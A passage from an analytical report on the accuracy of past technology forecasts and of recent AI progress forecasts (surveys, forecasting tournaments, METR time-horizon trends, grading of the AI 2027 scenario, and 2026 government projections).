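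| Study | Forecasts scored | Horizon | What counted as a hit | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, from one book | 33 years | Judges on average rated it a good prediction that had come true | About 45%: about 80% in computing and communication, under 50% in other fields |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 1 year upwards | It happened close to the forecast date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
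| Mullins | 423, from 16 documents | 10 to 36 years | It happened close to the forecast date | 36%, with little difference between horizons |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from five sources | 20 to 30 years | The technology was available somewhere by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |

Kott and Perconti's results would lead a planner to trust long-range forecasts, but Fye and colleagues' results would lead the same planner to ignore them. Much of the difference comes from how each study decided whether a forecast had come true.

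### "By 2020" and "in 2000"

Mullins and Fye and colleagues both allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, in either direction. If someone predicted in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If it happened in 1994, the forecast counted as a miss, even though the forecaster was right that the event would happen.

Kott and Perconti were much more lenient. They counted a technology as available if, by 2020, a prototype had passed its tests in any country, a company had offered it for sale, or someone was using it, even experimentally. It counted no matter how early it arrived, and whether or not armies had adopted it.

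Roessner's 1984 forecast that speech recognition would be in widespread use by 1992 could be scored as a hit or a miss, depending on whether the judge looks at availability or widespread use. Dragon began selling its dictation software in 1990, so the technology was available in time. The 30% rule required widespread use between about 1989 and 1994, but it came years later.

Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's sample, 236 (56%) described something that eventually happened, but only 152 (36%) got the date right to within 30%. Events were about as likely to come earlier than forecast as later.

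Fye and colleagues found that 14% of forecasts beyond ten years came true, while Mullins, using the same rule, found 37% for technology forecasts of at least ten years. The most likely reason for the difference is that they scored different forecasts. Open Philanthropy had picked Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, and her team could check only 435 of the 761 usable forecasts in them. Fye and colleagues also left out forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, according to Kott and Perconti.

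The 30% rule also gets easier to meet as forecasts get longer. It allows a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an eighteen-year window for a thirty-year one. So Mullins's finding that forecasts of more than twenty years did as well as ten-year ones doesn't show that people can date distant events as precisely as near ones.

### Who does the judging

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that Albright's eight judges differed greatly over how many of the 100 innovations had arrived. They agreed about satellite broadcasts to home receivers but disagreed about vaguer items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

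Some of the forecasts Mullins studied were worded so loosely that they seemed to predict things that already existed. A 1964 Rand Corporation study predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, though the US Army had used the bazooka since 1942. Her researchers had to assume they were misreading the forecast.

Forecasters tend to score higher when they grade their own predictions. The futurist Andy Hines writes on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues rated their own forecasts about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% accuracy for his, with only 3% wrong.

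Several outside reviewers have assessed *The Year 2000*. Albright's panel counted about 45% of the innovations on the book's list as successful forecasts. Mullins counted 12 of 32 forecasts from the book as hits, or 38%, though not all 32 came from that list. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, included the book among dozens of forecasting studies in *Megamistakes* and concluded that only about 20% of such forecasts prove accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, a 1989 review in The Christian Science Monitor. Schnaars was interested in which products people would buy, which is harder to predict than which ones engineers can build.

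### Why computing did better

The studies agree most clearly that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright's figure for computing was 80%. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain the difference from their data.

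The best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list included widespread business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication. The worst-rated included human hibernation, for hours or for months, and nuclear explosives for mining. Albright argues that the computing and communication forecasts did well because both fields already had a steady record of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. Cheaper equipment lets more people experiment, and their improvements lower the cost again.

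That is a good reason, and OTA's experience with hardware prices supports it. But other fields had impressive records in 1967 too. The economist Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that projecting past progress forward would have greatly overestimated what followed in materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics.

Forecasters may therefore have done well on computing because they were optimistic about everything and computing happened to boom. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* recounts a similar finding by Schnaars and a colleague, Sergio Carvalho, who read what people had written about the market for computers up to 1964. Despite the well-known remark, attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson Sr. in 1943, that the world might need about five computers, they found that experts underestimated computers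 only before 1950. In the 1950s experts had wildly high expectations, which held up because sales soared too. AT&T was just as hopeful about its Picturephone, but few people wanted one.

Kahn and Wiener's stated confidence helps show whether they knew which trends would last. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list of "very likely" innovations. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds no better than five to one, or 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have thought each item on the first list was more than 83% likely, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. They also wrote that they were not trying to predict the future, which makes their confidence harder to judge. The first list included both hibernation and office computers, so whatever Kahn and Wiener knew about the cost of computing, they did not use it to distinguish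 between the two.

### Trends against expert opinion

Mullins found that forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. The result fits the idea that steady trends are a good basis for forecasts, but it rests on few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 Rand study. Half the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA report on space, and without it the success rate for trends falls to 37%, about the same as for economic models.

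Mullins also reports that every method did better than random guessing, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time. Her test doesn't support this, because it checked whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass without being any better. The expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time after she removed outliers, slightly below her estimate for guessing.

In Fye and colleagues' sample, experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's data don't support the finding about experts. By the time she checked, about a third of the experts' predicted events had happened at all, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from quantitative trends.

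An older study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists did no better in their own field than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The computer forecasts followed the same pattern. OTA's forecast of falling prices held up much better than Roessner's forecast of how cheap machines would affect clerks.

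### Comparison with "no change"

Stekler and Thomas compared the Bureau's projections with simple rules. Few other studies of long-range forecasts make this comparison, but one by the psychologist Philip Tetlock does.

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders, including secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report how accurate the forecasts were in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

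The forecasts were graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

Tetlock and colleagues compared forecasters with two baselines. One always predicted no change, and the other gave every country the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, specialists easily beat both baselines over 10 and 25 years. They also beat the non-specialists, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057, where lower is better. The specialists' warnings were more reliable too. When they thought a country more likely than not to declare itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with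 45% for non-specialists.

Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes. Both groups did better than the frequency baseline, but their accuracy declined with the forecast's time horizon about two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, especially for forecasts 25 years ahead.

The study shows that experts can sometimes make accurate forecasts 25 years ahead, but it was small. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

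Over 25 years, the event in question happened in 5 of the 42 nuclear forecasts and 9 of the 40 border forecasts. Someone with no knowledge of the world who answered "no" every time would have been right 88% of the time on weapons and 78% on borders, which is better than Kott and Perconti's 76%. Their forecasters were mostly predicting new things, which is harder, but without a baseline we can't tell how much harder.

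Letting forecasters choose their own questions creates the same difficulty. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reported an average Brier score of 0.217 for its staff's forecasts and no clear link between their accuracy and how far ahead they looked. But the staff chose which forecasts to make, and people may attempt long-range ones mainly when they feel confident. Only 13% of the forecasts looked four or more years ahead.

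### Judging a single forecast

Suppose someone forecasts in 2026 that a new kind of machine will be in wide use in 2046. Under the 30% rule, the forecast counts as correct if that happens between 2040 and 2052, and Mullins's 37% for technology is a reasonable first guess at the chance that it will be correct. The chance is higher if the forecast is only that the machine will exist by 2046, and lower if the forecast is about the machine's effect on employment.

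The data do not improve much on that first guess. Mullins tried to predict which forecasts would succeed from their method, subject, horizon and origin, using every combination of up to four variables, and none of her models worked. Success rates for individual documents ranged from zero to 100%, though the extremes came from documents with only a few forecasts. The average is a poor guide to a particular forecast that has a good or bad argument behind it.

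A hit rate also can't show whether forecasters were too confident, because most of them never said how confident they were. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) lists this among the reasons he learned so little from past forecasting exercises, along with vague wording, missing baselines and weak incentives to be accurate. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the forecaster was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Scorers can make the problem worse, as Kott and Perconti did when they rewrote statements that a technology might be available by 2020, if research went well, as statements that it would be.

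Kott and Perconti also scored the forecasts as guides to research spending. They judged that 72 of the 81 pointed to research that had made significant progress and still attracted money. This test is generous, because a field can attract money for decades without producing a usable weapon.

Hit rates also leave out the technologies that forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study and of most others like it, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon nobody predicted as from a predicted one that never arrives. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed fifty years of American forecasts about factories and found that systems for integrating production disappointed in the 1980s, while internet use in the 1990s went far beyond what anyone expected.

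## How recent forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of artificial intelligence have had a reputation for being too optimistic since the field's early years. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

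### How the early forecasts became a warning

In the early 1970s the American and British governments cut their funding for AI research, and researchers grew wary of promising too much. Many people later concluded that AI is always over-hyped and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016) tested this view in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* by reading the old predictions in context.

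Some early forecasts were less extreme than their reputation. Simon thought that in 1980 people would still have the advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so he was not forecasting the end of human jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, the largest group, 42%, expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. Another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 27% expected them within 20 years, which was clearly wrong.

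Muehlhauser also found that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems for narrow tasks. In a collection of 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI, only three date from 1971 to 1992. The case that AI forecasters are habitually too optimistic therefore rests largely on one episode and a few people. Those people mistakenly treated success on a narrow problem such as chess as a sign that general intelligence was close. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised their methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons.

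Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and was one of the sceptics of the time, described the opposite mistake in 1963. He wrote that people extrapolate along a straight line while science tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative". The forecasting errors of the 2020s fit his description better than they fit Simon's example.

### The 2022 tournament

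In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 people on threats to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

Both groups underestimated AI. Three questions were about how well language models would score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

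| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If an event happens, a forecast that gave it a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The specialists' 8.6% forecast gets a better score, 0.84, but they also thought the result very unlikely.

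The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, however. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines did. Assuming faster progress in every technology because forecasters underestimated AI would have made the climate forecasts worse.

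Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-changing quantities. Even so, the result matches Stekler and Thomas's finding about the Bureau of Labor Statistics' industry projections.

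### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, but it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

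The 2023 survey's date for machines being able to do every task, 2047, is still in the future, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. When the survey asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two questions are so close in meaning that the 69-year gap suggests many respondents had no settled view.

Forecasts of particular achievements can be checked sooner. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers were asked when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Less than two years after the survey, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes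 problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd, a writer on AI and careers, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems nobody had solved. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became one of the few people to predict the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

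### Forecasts made in 2025

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Many of the forecasts he scored came from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The website AI Digest surveyed a different group, mostly in early 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030.

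| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | AI Digest median | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | AI Digest median | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | AI Digest median | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
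| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest median | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast FrontierMath scores in August 2025 and was more hopeful than most of the panel. Yet models passed his figure for the end of 2026 within about four months. That figure was lower than the one the AI Digest group had given for the end of 2025. By September 2026, models had nearly reached the 97% he had forecast for 2030.

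He gives two reasons for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster rate did last. He had also thought of scores as rising by a fixed amount in each period, which Shannon warned against. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%, but a forecaster who adds the same two points each time will expect only 12%.

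Todd's standard for company leaders' forecasts is more lenient than the scoring rules in earlier studies. He suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. An event that takes eighteen months instead of six is a year late, or 200% of the original horizon, which is far outside the 30% margin that Mullins and Fye and colleagues allowed. The leaders' forecasts look good mainly because other people's were off by years.

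Todd was also scoring a period when progress had just accelerated, which made cautious forecasts look bad. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Underestimation is therefore a feature of recent years, and shifting every AI forecast toward faster progress in 2021 would have made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

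The annual State of AI Report publishes all its predictions for the following year and their grades, which makes its record harder to exaggerate. It graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% fully right, about the same as the success rate Albright found for Kahn and Wiener's forecasts over 33 years. The shorter horizon doesn't seem to have helped much, probably because the report predicts specific events that could easily go either way.

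### METR's task-length trend

The most influential trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They then estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

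In March 2025 METR reported that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up in 2024. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would have grown about 3.3-fold in a year, to about 2.7 hours in early 2026.

The actual horizon was much longer than the seven-month trend implied. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. METR had also revised its tasks in the meantime. But even the lower bound is about twice what the trend implied.

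Forecasters who knew about the faster growth still underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra published in January, when the record time horizon was about five hours and the older trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 hours to allow for faster growth, and gave only a one in five chance to more than 40. Within two months Cotra, who had by then joined METR's staff, considered the forecast much too low. Most of the LEAP panel expected the stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

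The time-horizon measure has a flaw. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because some of the early growth was easy, a simple extrapolation should have been too high for later models. Instead it was too low, so the progress after 30 minutes is more impressive than the doubling times alone suggest.

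A bigger problem is that the trend may not describe other work as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on tasks where a computer could check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

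*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside two AI companies. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the tasks that models could handle in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as those at Google. He also finds that the gap is growing. The comparison is imperfect because he had to derive the METR figures from a general index of AI ability, and because real projects involve colleagues, old code and unclear instructions. But most work has those conditions, so a forecaster could have predicted the benchmark perfectly and still misjudged what work a company could hand over to AI.

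### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In the scenario, AI systems take over the coding at a leading company during 2027 and then the research, and superhuman AI follows within the year. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, but their median dates, which they considered as likely to be too early as too late, were further off. Critics who treat 2027 as a firm prediction therefore misread the forecast.

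The scenario makes many numerical predictions, so its writers have been able to grade it several times. They measure how fast events are moving compared with the story. At a pace of 50%, something the story placed a year ahead would take two years.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but its market value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

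That 65% depends on the graders' choice to average over categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, and they did not want that category to dominate the result. Their original graph of time horizons contained an error. Coding ability had moved at 66% of the expected pace when measured against the faulty line, and at 104% when measured against the line they had meant to draw.

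*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the story again in August and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The update dropped some predictions that had already come due, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise since the previous grading may come from the change of questions. It still counted clear misses, including the predictions that the Chinese government would merge its AI projects in mid-2026 and that the public would pay far more attention to AI than the survey used for the grading showed.

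Mullins's 30% rule allows an event to be up to 30% late, which means a pace of at least 77% of the one forecast, since 1 ÷ 0.77 is about 1.3. The February grade is below 77%, and the August range extends both below and above it. This is a good result for a detailed scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction, though it covers only sixteen months, and the most dramatic events were still to come.

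The writers moved their own dates later during 2025, then in April 2026 moved them earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The writers had seen three months of strong results and shortened their estimate of the doubling time.

The next revision was much larger. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put events five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They now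 expect AI that can replace human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

The scenario's most important prediction, how much AI speeds up AI research, is also the one with the weakest evidence. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not surprise it. Anyone can look up revenue or benchmark scores, but nobody has a direct measure of how fast AI research would be going without AI. The comparison also depends heavily on the starting estimate. By February the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, which was the main reason it judged reality to be behind the scenario on this measure.

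### Revenue, jobs and longer horizons

Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy and public opinion should be scored separately, because they have erred in both directions. The AI Digest group was more excited about AI than almost anyone and got most of the benchmarks about right, but it predicted barely half of actual AI revenue. Epoch AI found that many of the forecasters had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, in line with past growth. It grew about 4.8-fold, so extending the past trend would have failed too. The same group overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when about 0.6% did.

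Todd, like most forecasters, expected AI to have little visible effect on total output or employment by now, and that has been right so far. AI revenue can grow quickly for some time before national statistics show much, because even $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of the American economy. His one forecast that may prove too high was a median of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

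Most of these tests suited trend extrapolation because they covered only one to three years, which left the past rate little time to change, and concerned regularly published numbers. Forecasters still had to choose which trend to follow, and the seven-month and four-month doubling times for METR's measure give very different forecasts after only a year. Governments most want to know about effects on jobs, but there is no comparable series to extend for these. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they lacked such data.

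Success over short periods may also be weak evidence of success over longer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy in the tournament and their views of the dangers facing humanity by 2100. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

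## What current government forecasts of AI assume

Governments have to decide what to regulate and which skills to fund long before anyone can check a forecast for 2030. Four official documents from 2026 illustrate how they are approaching these decisions. More than 100 independent experts, some nominated by governments and bodies such as the United Nations, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper published the same month, described four futures. In June, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) described five. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its job projections for 2025 to 2035.

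| Document | What goes in | What comes out | Date | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Growth in computing power, data and training methods; test scores; surveys of forecasters | A range from stagnation to rapid acceleration, with a few specific numbers | 2027 to 2030 | For a few events |
| Hobbs and colleagues | The same trends, plus interviews with experts | Four scenarios, with the length of task AI could do in each | Mid-2030 | None |
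| Government Office for Science | Expert judgement on six uncertainties | Five scenarios | 2030 | None |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Population, past productivity, staffing ratios | Employment in each of 831 occupations | 2035 | None |

### Scenarios without odds

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence available up to October 2025 to describe AI in 2030 if progress stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated. To make the four scenarios concrete, they extended the trend in METR's 50% time horizon. For software, they started from a horizon of a little over two hours and a doubling time of seven months.

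| Scenario | Assumption | Software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The length doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | The length keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

Hobbs and colleagues convert minutes into 24-hour days, so a 24-day task is 576 hours of human work, or more than three months at 40 hours a week.

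The OECD paper's figure for 2030 if progress stalls, four hours, was already too low when the paper came out. METR's estimate for the best model reached 12 hours that February, a number the Government Office for Science quotes, and even the low end of METR's uncertainty range was above four hours. AI progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the paper assumes.

At the other end, the accelerated scenario depends on the assumption that each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". At 30%, AI would reach that scenario in 2027, and at 3%, in 2034. Leontief and Duchin's forecast of clerical jobs depended just as heavily on one assumption about word processors, but Hobbs and colleagues improved on it by publishing how much their answer changes when the assumption does.

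The method extends OTA's extrapolation of computing costs by using several possible rates instead of one. The paper also compares AI to older technologies, as CONTU did when it likened the computer to a camera, but it uses a different comparison for each scenario. These include passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off around 1960, and computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades. CONTU used its comparison to settle a question, but the paper's comparisons suggest different outcomes, so they cannot settle anything.

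Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because, they argue, the evidence cannot rule out any of the four OECD scenarios and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. That is a good reason to give wide ranges but a weaker reason to give no odds. Tetlock's specialists put probabilities on political events 25 years away, and some of their forecasts were much better than chance. Since the OECD scenarios range from a plateau to machines that surpass people at nearly everything, almost any outcome will fit one of them.

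The Government Office for Science instead built its scenarios by combining uncertainties. In 2023 its staff and more than 70 experts chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the ones that made no sense, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13. For the 2026 edition the office rewrote the scenarios and, after comments from reviewers, treated job losses and AI adoption as separate uncertainties.

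This change avoids inferring the number of lost jobs directly from what a machine can do. In two of the new scenarios, AI can do most tasks that a person could do remotely. In one, "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most of the work and many new jobs appear. In the other, "Transformation Economy", AI displaces a large proportion of office and professional workers by 2030. Roessner's forecast for banks and insurers assumed fixed demand, which ruled out such a difference.

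The office argues that scenarios suit deep uncertainty, which no one can remove by collecting data or calculating probabilities. The scenarios are meant to let departments check whether a policy would work in each of the five futures. Departments can choose a policy that works in all five without knowing how likely each one is, but a minister who can afford only one of two programmes needs those probabilities.

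Despite its disclaimers, the document makes some implicit forecasts. Even the lowest score on its capability scale describes AI that is substantially better in 2030 than in 2026, so none of the five futures includes the plateau that the OECD paper describes as plausible. The office also expects AI to become the main source of growth in British productivity, and a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced models. Anyone can check these claims in 2030, but the scenarios themselves will be harder to score because they leave out any action by the British government, which will presumably act.

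### The numbers in the safety report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces the OECD scenarios and reports little agreement among experts on which is most likely. Its own reasoning starts with what developers put into AI. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the training data about 2.5-fold. Better methods have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. According to the report, this growth could continue until about 2030 before shortages of electricity, chips or data stop it.

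When training computation grows fivefold a year, small differences in assumptions change a forecast greatly. The chapter's summary gives a 125-fold increase by 2030, while the main text gives about 3,000-fold. Growth at that rate reaches 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five, so the two figures probably count from different years.

The report also contains a few forecasts that can be checked. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026. The report also projects that, if the seven-month doubling trend continued, AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 with an 80% success rate. At that success rate, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete tasks lasting 26 minutes. If the trend had held from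 there, AI would have passed three hours around March 2027, but it did so in April 2026.

Another forecast, from a pilot study, has not yet been resolved. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that a coming two-year period would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier rate. Superforecasters gave it an 8% chance. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was about twice the historical rate, with a wide margin of error.

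The forecasts assume that AI can take years to come into use after it does well in tests. Many old forecasts of speech recognition were wrong because they assumed this would happen quickly. According to the current forecasts, programmers adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years, while diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years to reach ordinary hospitals.

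The International AI Safety Report defends publishing so few forecasts by citing an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, but those that wait for firm proof may leave people unprotected. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* announced updates between the annual editions. But the 2026 edition still used evidence from before December 2025, and models overtook its mathematics forecast within months.

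### The Bureau's assumption of ordinary progress

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that American employment will grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That is growth of 3.5%, down from 10.9% in the previous decade, mainly because the population is ageing and growing more slowly. The Bureau expects AI to create work for data scientists (up 34.6%) and in companies that run data centres (up 25.1%). It expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100, or 4.0%, the largest loss of any group.

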